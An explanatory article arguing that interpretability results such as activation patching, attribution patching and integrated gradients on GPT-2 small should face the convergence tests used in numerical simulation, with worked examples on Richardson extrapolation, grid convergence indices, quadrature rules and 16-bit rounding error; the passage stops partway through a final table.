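# Convergence testing as a standard for interpretability results

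## What attribution, patching and probing measure

Convergence testing means repeating an approximate calculation at finer and finer settings to see whether the answer settles, and how fast. Engineers who simulate airflow or heat do it routinely, and some engineering journals reject papers that leave it out. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, also rely on approximations. They replace integrals with sums and exact effects with gradient-based estimates, and they use a few hundred prompts to represent a whole kind of text. They check these approximations much less often than engineers do. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, observe that researchers seldom estimate the uncertainty of the internal mechanisms they report.

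### The model and the task

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. To produce the logits, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with the input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

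GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. At each token position it carries a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer contains 12 attention heads. A head working at one position gives weights to the earlier positions and copies information from the ones with high weight. Only the heads move information between positions. The rest of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. The model is very small by current standards, but researchers know its internals so well that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) still used it as a test case.

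Much of that knowledge comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer to "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the name-swapped version the corrupted prompt. The two prompts differ in one word, so any difference between the model's activations on them must come from that word.

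To measure an effect, researchers have to reduce the model's output to a single number, the metric. The usual metric for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

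Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the logit difference is more sensitive than accuracy. If a head consistently shifts the logits towards one answer but never enough to change which answer the model gives, the logit difference changes and accuracy doesn't. Nanda also notes in *Attribution Patching* that the logit difference cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as the mechanism for recognising that some name comes next.

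GPT-2 small's score on this task depends on the prompts and the metric, and changing the metric can change the score a good deal. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored the model by whether the first word it wrote was the right name, and got 79.7% on 300 prompts. That percentage is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' because the prompts differed as well as the metric.

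### Attribution and patching

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric would change if one shifted that activation slightly and held everything else fixed. Gradients are appealing because a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes, yields the gradient for every activation at once.

Input attribution uses gradients to divide the credit for one output among the pieces of the input. In the example, it would quantify how much the second "John" contributed to the preference for "Mary". Integrated gradients, the most relevant version here, moves in steps from a neutral baseline input to the real one and averages the gradients along the way. The scores should add up to the total change in the metric between the baseline and the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,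 Chughtai et al., 2025) classes such methods as explanations of why a model made one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability has the broader aim of explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems.

Activation patching is the standard tool for that broader question. The experimenter overwrites part of the network's internal state during one run with the value it had in another run. (Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list its other names, among them causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.) The procedure takes three runs:

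1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say one attention head, with its saved clean value. Let the rest of the network recompute, and record the metric again.

If the third run moves the logit difference back towards "Mary", that head's output carries some of the information about who gave the drink. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones carry this information.

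Some notation will save words. Let M be the metric, a the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and δ the change the patch makes to it. With the input and the rest of the network fixed, M is a function of that activation alone, and the exact effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a).

Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means as good as the clean run, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) do in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Nanda warns that this scale can mislead. With name-swapped prompts, the logit difference runs from roughly −3.5 in the corrupted run to +3.5 in the clean run, so an intervention that merely erased all difference between the names would bring it to zero and score 0.5.

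Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, which finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer. Méloux and colleagues patch corrupted activations into the clean run, which finds components the answer depends on. If two heads do the same job, either may be sufficient and neither necessary, so the two directions can identify quite different sets of components in the same network.

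Even an exactly measured effect may change when other parts of the model change. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, Kadu and colleagues argue that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. When they directly tested one connection in the IOI mechanism, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This supports assuming a stable effect for that connection, but the assumption remains untested elsewhere unless similar checks have been done.

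The practical trouble with activation patching is that every component needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, gets round this by multiplying the slope at a by the size of the change:

∇M(a) · δ.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient. Since a and δ are usually long lists of numbers, the dot means multiplying the gradient and δ entry by entry and adding the results. Two forward runs and one backward pass are now enough to estimate the effect of every component. For GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when scoring every head at every position. However, the estimate treats M as a straight line between a and a + δ.

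### Circuits and probes

To explain a behaviour rather than just list the heads that matter for it, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads largely by hand. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others steer attention away from "John", and a group they called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Syed, Rager and Conmy automate the search in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies the gradient estimate to the connections between components and prunes the weakest.

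The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when researchers switch off the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names, and left the MLPs intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without several of the 26 heads did about as well, so high faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete.

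A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Probing doesn't intervene on the model. In the IOI example, Makelov and colleagues work with three natural properties: the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject, and which of the two comes first. If a small classifier can recover the indirect object from the activations at layer 8, those activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues 2026) says that a probe targets a correlation, while patching targets the effect of an intervention.

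A probe can also succeed by detecting a surface feature of the prompt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one on the 768 numbers of the residual stream at layer 8 to predict which prompts GPT-2 small would get wrong. It reached an AUC of 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in 45 of their 300 prompts the object being given was "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. On these counts, a rule that flagged every prompt containing "the keys" would reach an AUC of 0.84 without using the network's activations.

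### Estimands and estimators

Joshi and colleagues borrow two useful terms from statistics. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it.

For a single pair of prompts, activation patching computes its estimand exactly, up to rounding error. But researchers normally want the average effect over all prompts of that kind, and they have only a sample. Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery as estimating this population average from a finite dataset, often using EAP to approximate the effect on each prompt as well. A selection rule then turns the estimated scores into a circuit.

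| Method | Estimand | Usual estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Attribution from the average gradient over the whole path from baseline to input | The same, from a finite number of points on the path |
| Activation patching | Mean of M(a + δ) − M(a) over all prompts of the kind | Mean over the prompts in the dataset |
| Attribution patching | As for activation patching | Mean of ∇M(a) · δ over the prompts in the dataset |
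| Probe | How well a classifier of the given type can recover the property from the activations | Score of one trained classifier on prompts it has not seen |
| Circuit faithfulness | Share of the model's mean performance that survives a stated ablation | The same share on the prompts in the dataset |

As the table suggests, two papers may disagree about which attention heads matter because they estimated the same quantity and one did it badly, or because they estimated different quantities. More computation should settle the dispute in the first case but can't in the second.

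### Where error enters

There are four places: finite steps, linearisation, finite data, and the choices that define the question.

A toy case shows how finite-step error and linearisation error are related. Let M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 1. The exact effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at the starting point is 2, so attribution patching returns 2, and the missing 1 is linearisation error. Splitting the path into two halves and averaging the slopes at the start of each gives 2.5. Four steps give 2.75 and eight give 2.875. The remaining error comes from using finite steps, and it halves each time the number of steps doubles. Real networks have less regular nonlinearities, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to those downstream of the component under study.

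Results from too few prompts can mislead even when each effect is computed exactly. "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total logit difference in his example. A researcher who ran only that pair of prompts, in one direction, would confuse the bias with the mechanism. Running the pair in both directions cancels the bias, and adding more names and sentences averages out other accidental effects.

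Results also depend on the choice of metric, baseline, method of corrupting the prompt, and values that replace an ablated head. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts in two ways, by swapping the name and by adding random noise to the model's representation of it. The two methods identified different sets of heads whichever metric they used. Taking more steps or using more prompts would not make the results agree, because the two methods measure different things. Strictly speaking, this becomes an error only when a paper drops the qualification and describes a head as "important" instead of "important when we swap the names".

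Researchers can partly guard against all of these problems. Doubling the number of steps is easy, and so is running the exact patch on a handful of heads. Redrawing the prompts or trying a second kind of corruption takes longer. All of these checks take computing time and space in the paper, and most are currently optional, so a standard would have to specify which ones a published result must report.

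## How numerical analysts test for convergence

The toy calculation for M(a) = a² illustrates most of the method. With one, two, four and eight steps, it gave 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875. The gaps between successive estimates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones will add up to 0.125, so we could work out the exact answer, 3, without knowing it in advance. Numerical analysts have made this kind of extrapolation a standard procedure, and they have also learned when it fails.

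### Errors that shrink at a predictable rate

A fluid simulation replaces equations that hold at every point in space with arithmetic on a grid of cells. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, defines the discretisation error as the difference between the answer on the grid and the exact solution of the original equations. A method is consistent if its discretised equations approach the original ones as the cell or step size, h, goes to zero, and convergent if its answers approach the exact answer. A consistent method can fail to converge because small errors can grow as a calculation moves forward. A method is stable if it keeps these errors from growing. By Lax's equivalence theorem, a consistent method for a well-posed linear problem converges if and only if it is stable. The equations of fluid flow and neural networks are both nonlinear,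 so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for either and people have to test for it.

When h is small enough, the error of a convergent method usually behaves like

error ≈ C hᵖ,

where C is a constant that depends on the problem and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. To make the error 100 times smaller, a first-order method needs steps 100 times finer and a second-order method needs them only 10 times finer.

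Analysts can often derive p by expanding the method in a Taylor series, and they call the result the formal order. The simplest scheme for heat conduction, for example, is first order in time and second order in space. The observed order is the p that the computed answers follow. The two should agree, but only in the asymptotic range, where h is small enough for C hᵖ to dominate the terms with higher powers of h. On a coarser grid those other terms matter, and refining the grid can even increase the error for a while.

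### Extrapolating to a step of zero

Take two runs, one with step h and one with a coarser step rh, and call the answers Q₁ and Q₂. If Q is the exact answer, then

Q₁ = Q + C hᵖ
Q₂ = Q + C rᵖhᵖ.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives Q₂ − Q₁ = C hᵖ(rᵖ − 1). So the error of the finer run, C hᵖ, equals (Q₂ − Q₁)/(rᵖ − 1), and taking it away from Q₁ leaves

Q = Q₁ + (Q₁ − Q₂)/(rᵖ − 1).

This is Richardson extrapolation, which L. F. Richardson used in 1910 to estimate the stresses in a masonry dam from two solutions he had worked out by hand. For the toy case with four and eight steps, r = 2 and p = 1, so the formula gives 2.875 + 0.125 = 3. This result is exact because the toy error has no higher-order terms. In real problems, the extrapolated value is a better estimate but not an exact answer.

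It is easy to forget to divide by rᵖ − 1, and Roy complains that researchers often report the plain difference between two runs as if it were the error. If two runs differ by 5%, the estimated error is 0.71% for a third-order method with a step twice as fine, but 9.1% for a first-order method with a step only 1.5 times finer. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on NASA's website, points out that choosing r close to 1 can make the plain difference as small as one likes. Agreement between a run with 100 steps and one with 101 is therefore almost no evidence of convergence.

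The extrapolation above takes p for granted. A third run, with step r²h and answer Q₃, makes it possible to measure p instead. By the same algebra, Q₃ − Q₂ = C hᵖrᵖ(rᵖ − 1), which is rᵖ times Q₂ − Q₁. Taking logarithms,

p = ln[(Q₃ − Q₂)/(Q₂ − Q₁)] / ln r.

For two, four and eight steps in the toy case, the differences are −0.25 and −0.125. Their ratio is 2, so p = 1, as expected.

### A worked example

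When a fluid flows over a downward step, part of it circles back behind the step before the main stream meets the floor again. The distance from the step to that meeting point is the reattachment length. Celik, Ghia, Roache and Freitas use this length as an example in the procedure they wrote to accompany the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*. A two-dimensional simulation gave a dimensionless length of 6.063 with 18,000 cells, 5.972 with 8,000 and 5.863 with 4,500.

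In two dimensions the width of a cell goes as one over the square root of the number of cells. The finest grid is therefore √(18,000/8,000) = 1.5 times finer than the middle one, which is √(8,000/4,500) = 1.33 times finer than the coarsest. Since these ratios differ, the short formula for p doesn't apply, and one has to solve

(Q₃ − Q₂)/(Q₂ − Q₁) = 1.5ᵖ(1.33ᵖ − 1)/(1.5ᵖ − 1).

The left side is 0.109/0.091, or about 1.20. The right side is 1.00 for p = 1 and 1.40 for p = 2, and it reaches 1.20 at p = 1.53. With p unrounded, 1.5ᵖ − 1 is 0.863, so the correction to the finest run is 0.091/0.863 = 0.1055 and the extrapolated length is 6.1685.

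The procedure then reports an error band, which Patrick Roache devised and named the grid convergence index (GCI):

GCI = 1.25 × |(Q₁ − Q₂)/Q₁| / (rᵖ − 1).

Here that is 1.25 × 0.0150/0.863, or 2.2%. The band is centered on the finest run's result and extends from about 5.93 to 6.19. The extrapolated value is just below its upper end.

The 1.25 is a factor of safety. With a factor of 1, the band would end exactly at the extrapolated value. Roy argues that the true answer is as likely to lie beyond that value as short of it, so such a band would contain the true answer only about half the time, while the usual aim is 95%. Roache recommended a factor of 3 for two grids, where the analyst has to assume p, and 1.25 for three grids whose observed order matches the formal order. These numbers come from experience with test cases, not from a proof. Roy warns that no factor is sure to be large enough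 far outside the asymptotic range.

How closely the observed order must match the formal order is a judgement. *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) describes one explicit rule for second-order methods, in which the factor is 1.25 if the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2, and 3 otherwise. By that rule, an observed order of 1.53 would turn the 2.2% into 5.2%. The rule is arguably too harsh for this simulation, which mixed first-order and second-order schemes and so could be expected to have an order near 1.5. Still, readers need to know which factor the author used, because the same three numbers can support one band more than twice as wide as another.

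One popular check on the asymptotic range is weak because it uses an observed order calculated from the same runs it is meant to test. The NPARC tutorial applies it to the pressure recovery of an inlet, which is 0.97050, 0.96854 and 0.96178 on grids whose spacing differs by a factor of r = 2. The observed order p is 1.786, the extrapolated value is 0.97130 and the GCI is 0.103%. The tutorial then divides the coarser pair's GCI by rᵖ times the finer pair's, gets 1.002, and concludes that the runs are well within the asymptotic range. Because p was calculated from these three runs, the ratio simplifies to Q₁/Q₂, the finest answer divided by the second finest, which is close to 1 whenever those two answers are close to each other. Comparing the observed order with the formal one (1.79 against 2 here) is more informative, as is adding a fourth grid to see whether p stays about the same.

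Even a sound GCI covers only part of the error. According to the procedure, the 2.2% "does not account for modeling errors". The flow over the step is turbulent, and simulations of turbulent flow commonly use a simplified model of the smallest eddies. An infinitely fine grid would give that model's exact solution, which might still differ from the flow of real water or air.

### When the answers go back and forth

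The answers don't always approach their limit from one side. Phillips and Roy distinguish four cases by dividing the change from the middle grid to the finest by the change from the coarsest grid to the middle.

| Finer change ÷ coarser change | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Steady convergence |
| Above 1 | Steady divergence |
| Between −1 and 0 | Oscillatory convergence |
| Below −1 | Oscillatory divergence |

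Celik and his co-authors include an oscillatory case, the velocity at one point behind the step. The velocity is 6.0909 on the coarsest grid, 5.9624 on the middle grid and 6.0042 on the finest. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.33, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the formula for the order p fails. Their procedure uses the absolute value instead, which gives an order of 1.51 and a GCI of 0.5%. Phillips and Roy regard the order as undefined in this case and recommend setting it to 0.5. With that value and a safety factor of 3, the GCI becomes 5.0%, ten times as large.

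Such cases are common at single points. Across 22 points of the same turbulent flow, the observed order ranged from 0.012 to 8.47, although the average was a reasonable 1.49, and convergence was oscillatory at a fifth of the points. In a simpler, laminar flow, it was oscillatory at 80% of them. A summary quantity can converge long before its parts do, so anyone making claims about the parts, whether points in a flow or heads in a network, should test the parts.

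### Why smaller steps are not always better

So far it has looked as if a finer step could only help, given enough computing time. That stops being true once rounding errors matter, and the clearest example is the forward difference, which estimates a slope as

f′(x) ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h.

By Taylor's theorem, the formula is off by about h|f″|/2 because the function curves between x and x + h. This part shrinks with h. But the computer also gets each value of f wrong by up to some small amount ε. The difference of two values can then be wrong by 2ε, and dividing by a small h magnifies that. The total error is at most about

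h|f″|/2 + 2ε/h.

*Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) shows that a step of h = 2√(ε/|f″|) minimises this bound.

The size of ε depends on the number format. Higham (2018), in *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, gives the largest relative rounding error as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 3.91 × 10⁻³ for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range of magnitudes with only about three significant digits. If f and f″ are both near 1, the best step is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.12 in bfloat16. The bound then works out as follows:

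| Step h | Error bound, 32-bit | Error bound, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 16 |
| 0.00001 | 0.012 | 780 |

A researcher working in bfloat16 who shrinks the step from 0.125 to 0.01, expecting a better answer, may get a useless one. The numbers just above 1 in this format are 0.0078 apart, so at x = 1 a step of 0.001 gives 1.001, which rounds back to 1, and the estimated slope is zero.

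Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a small, randomly initialised network. They used central differences, which compare f(x + h) with f(x − h) and are second order. As the step shrank, the error fell and then rose. In bfloat16 the error was lowest at a step of about 0.3, comparable to the whole domain, and they concluded that the format has no usable range of steps. By contrast, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which changed the parameters of GPT2-Large in bfloat16, found a range of steps that worked, bounded below by round-off and above by curvature. However, its error measure covered only the direction of the vector of estimated derivatives, which is easier to get right than both direction and size. The best step also depended heavily on the model, so a value from one network should be tested again before it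 is used on another.

This matters for interpretability because language models mostly run in 16 bits. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) calls bfloat16 the default precision for fine-tuning them. The choice of 16-bit format also affects results. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared models run in bfloat16 and in fp16, another 16-bit format, always picking the most likely next token. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. The outputs tended to diverge where the two leading tokens had almost the same logit.

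Gradients from a backward pass have no step size, so the V-shaped trade-off doesn't apply to them, but rounding still affects them. Lee compared bfloat16 and 32-bit gradients in Gemma-4, an open model from Google, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The test used long prompts with images and measured gradients with respect to the layers' outputs, which attribution patching relies on. In the 48-layer version, the gradients agreed well from the top layer down to layer 21, where the similarity was 0.96, but by layer 17 it had fallen to 0.2. Switching only the backward pass to 32 bits did not help, because the error came from rounding in the forward pass.

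The damage varies a lot between models and prompts. For short text prompts, the median similarity in Gemma-4's lowest layers was about 0.7, and Qwen3.8-27B did much better than Gemma-4 on the same image prompts. Prompts for the indirect-object task are shorter still, so there is no reason to assume that old results on GPT-2 small are affected in the same way. Lee's check takes little compute and is easy to repeat. He added random noise to the activations in 32-bit arithmetic and measured how the gradient changed. Noise of one part in a million left it unchanged, so the 32-bit gradient was a fair reference. At one part in ten thousand, 7 of 10 gradients dropped below a similarity of 0.9, and bfloat16 disturbs the activations far more than that.

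### Stopping an iteration too soon

Many calculations reach their answer by repeated improvement, and the analyst has to decide when to stop. An answer can change very little between passes while its error is still large. If each pass removes 1% of the remaining error, an answer that moved by 0.001 in the last pass can still be off by about 0.1. Roy prefers to look at the residual, the amount by which the current answer fails to satisfy the discretised equations. The Journal of Fluids Engineering procedure estimates the error itself from how quickly the changes shrink.

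This error can spoil a convergence test because extrapolation uses small differences between runs and amplifies any other errors in them. Under the procedure, the iteration error should be at least ten times smaller than the discretisation error, while Roy recommends that both iteration and rounding errors be a hundred times smaller before calculating an observed order. An unfinished iteration also acts like noise in a finite difference, as Shi and colleagues note. If a solver stops with errors of 0.0001, the best step in the example above is 0.02, even if the computer carries more digits. Researchers fit most probes by iteration too, so a probe's score may reflect where training stopped.

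### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Roache (1998), adopting the phrasing of earlier writers, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Verification is mathematical and can be done without a laboratory, while validation needs evidence about the real-world system the equations are supposed to describe. The *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy* of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) also separates the accuracy of a solution from the merits of the assumed model.

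A convergence test is a form of verification, but an incomplete one. In the earlier example, M(a) = a², a programmer might mistakenly code the slope as a instead of 2a. Two, four and eight steps would then give 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375. The observed order would be exactly 1, as theory predicts, so the test would pass, but the extrapolated answer of 1.5 would be half the correct value. Comparing it with the exact effect would expose the mistake.

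Most fluid problems have no known exact solution, so engineers construct a problem that has one. In the method of manufactured solutions, they choose a smooth formula, substitute it into the equations, and add the terms needed to make it an exact solution. They run the code on the modified equations and check that the error falls at the formal order as the grid is refined. Roy describes two flow codes that were tested this way on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both were about second-order accurate, as designed. Roy considers this the most demanding test of a code, because even small mistakes tend to change the order.

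Passing a convergence test is evidence that a calculation is approaching a definite value, and the test gives an estimate of how far it still has to go. A pass cannot show that this value answers the researcher's question. The same is true outside fluid mechanics. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) test learned differential equations this way in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, and say that a pass shows a network has learned some continuous model, not necessarily the true one. The test can also wrongly indicate convergence. If a function has a narrow spike that falls between the points of all three grids, the three answers may agree perfectly and all miss it. Repeating the calculation on a much finer grid, or with the grid points shifted, can help catch this.

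## Integration steps in integrated gradients

The toy case M(a) = a² was an integrated-gradients calculation with a single input, which moved from a baseline of 1 to 2. Real models have thousands of inputs, and researchers who test the number of steps often check only whether the scores add up to the right total. This check catches many mistakes, but it can miss large errors in the individual scores, which are what people read.

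### The formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. For images the baseline might be a black picture. For text it might be a prompt whose embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, are all zero. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

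As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why an average is necessary using the function g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The operation max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is common in neural networks. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give x no credit. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the correct answer of 1.

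The attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The function may have corners, as g does, provided it is continuous and has a well-behaved gradient almost everywhere.

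A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it uses m of them:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

This is a Riemann sum with the gradient taken at the end of each step. The number of steps, m, is a numerical setting, so its effect should vanish as m grows. The baseline is a defining setting because it determines which change in the output the method attributes to the input features.

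### The completeness gap

With finitely many steps, the estimated attributions usually miss the total. The completeness gap is the size of the miss:

gap = Σᵢ (estimated IGᵢ) − [F(x) − F(x′)].

Captum, a popular attribution library for PyTorch, can return this number alongside the attributions under the name "convergence delta". The name is misleading because a convergence test needs runs at several step counts, while the delta comes from a single run.

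Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the gap equals the quadrature error for the integral of dF/dα, which is the error from approximating that integral by a weighted sum. The proof sums over features before summing over steps. At each point on the line, the features' terms sum to dF/dα, so the total of the estimated attributions is a Riemann sum for the integral. The integral's exact value is F(x) − F(x′), and the gap is the difference between the Riemann sum and this value.

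This makes the gap unusually useful for a numerical check, because two forward passes give the exact total. The code that used a instead of 2a as the slope of a² passed the convergence test, but its completeness gap would have settled at −1.5 and exposed the mistake. A gap that stops shrinking as the steps get smaller usually means a bug or rounding error.

The gap is much less informative about individual features. If eᵢ is the error in feature i's attribution, the gap is the signed sum of the eᵢ. If the gap is 0.3, the absolute errors must add up to at least 0.3, but individual errors can be large even when the gap is zero, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

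### Quadrature rules

The estimate depends on where the m points are placed as well as how many there are. For M(a) = a², taking the slope at the start of each step gave estimates that were too low. Taking it at the end gives 4, 3.5 and 3.25 for one, two and four steps, which are too high by the same amounts. Taking it at the midpoint, a = 1.5, gives the exact answer, 3, with a single step.

The integral in integrated gradients can be approximated with the left, right or midpoint rule. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right estimates and uses m + 1 points for m steps. Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses m points whose positions and weights make the result exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1.

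The table compares the rules on two functions of one variable. The smooth function is eˣ, with baseline 0, input 1 and exact attribution e − 1. The kinked function is g, with baseline 0, input 3 and exact attribution 1. Each entry is the error as a percentage of the exact attribution. For Gauss-Legendre, the number of steps means the number of points.

| Rule | Smooth, 5 steps | Smooth, 10 steps | Kinked, 5 steps | Kinked, 10 steps | Kinked, 20 steps |
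|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −9.7 | −4.9 | +20 | +20 | +5 |
| Right | +10.3 | +5.1 | −40 | −10 | −10 |
| Midpoint | −0.17 | −0.04 | +20 | −10 | +5 |
| Trapezoid | +0.33 | +0.08 | −10 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Gauss-Legendre | under 10⁻⁹ | under 10⁻⁹ | +7.3 | +5.7 | +4.7 |

On the smooth function, the left and right rules converge at first order and the midpoint and trapezoid rules at second order, as theory predicts. Five Gauss-Legendre points reduce the error to the limit of 32-bit precision. Moving each point of the right rule back by half a step turns it into the midpoint rule. With m points, this gives exactly the same estimate as Richardson extrapolation of the right rule from m and 2m steps, with half as many gradient evaluations.

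Most of these advantages disappear on the kinked function. The gradient of g drops suddenly from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the line, and because the rules choose their points without regard to the drop, each can misplace it by up to roughly one step. The left and right rules can therefore be wrong by as much as 3/m, and guaranteeing an error below 1% would take 300 steps. The error shrinks in the long run, but unevenly. The right rule gives 0.9 at both 10 and 20 steps, so a researcher who doubled the steps once and saw no change would accept an answer that is 10% too low.

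Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers also have gradients that are constant along stretches of the line, with jumps in between. They have many kinks, though, and each usually matters much less than the single kink in g. GPT-2 and most later language models use smooth variants of ReLU, so a high-order rule should eventually converge faster than a low-order one. However, a sharp bend within one step acts like a kink until the steps are small enough to resolve it.

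Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ReLUs in a graph neural network, a model for data such as molecules, with quadratic functions. The output is then a polynomial in the inputs. With four such blocks, the gradient along the line has degree at most 15, so eight Gauss-Legendre points are enough to integrate it exactly (2 × 8 − 1 = 15). In their tests, the gap fell to the limit of 32-bit precision at exactly eight points. The guarantee covers every feature separately, since each one's gradient is a polynomial of limited degree, so errors that cancel are not a concern. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five datasets and rose slightly on the fifth. But the guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs or softmax attention, including ordinary language models.

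For other models, a plot of the gap against the number of steps can show the observed order of convergence. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for a variant of the method that passes credit back to upstream causes, for example from a gene to the regulator that switches it on. The points fall on a line when both axes are logarithmic, and the gap roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles, as expected for a first-order method. The gap includes both the integration error and the error from estimating a derivative by finite differences, which the variant also requires. At 100 steps, the gap was between 0.14% and 0.20% of the output change.

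In the same experiment, plain integrated gradients had a gap below 0.00001% with 100 steps. One step would have done equally well, because the model was a Lasso regression, which is linear and so has the same gradient everywhere. A fairer comparison comes from the paper's data on how cells respond to interferon, with 6,941 genes as features. There the median gap, in units of the model's output, was 0.0033 for plain integrated gradients and 0.0675 for the causal variant.

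### Why a zero gap is not enough

Now take two copies of g with opposite signs:

F(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) − g(x₂),

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The exact attributions are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and the output is 0 at both ends. With five steps, the right rule evaluates the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two points lie on the sloping part of g, so x₁ gets 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 and x₂ gets −0.8. Each is wrong by 20%, but the two errors cancel and the gap is exactly zero. The same happens at every step count:

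| Steps | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
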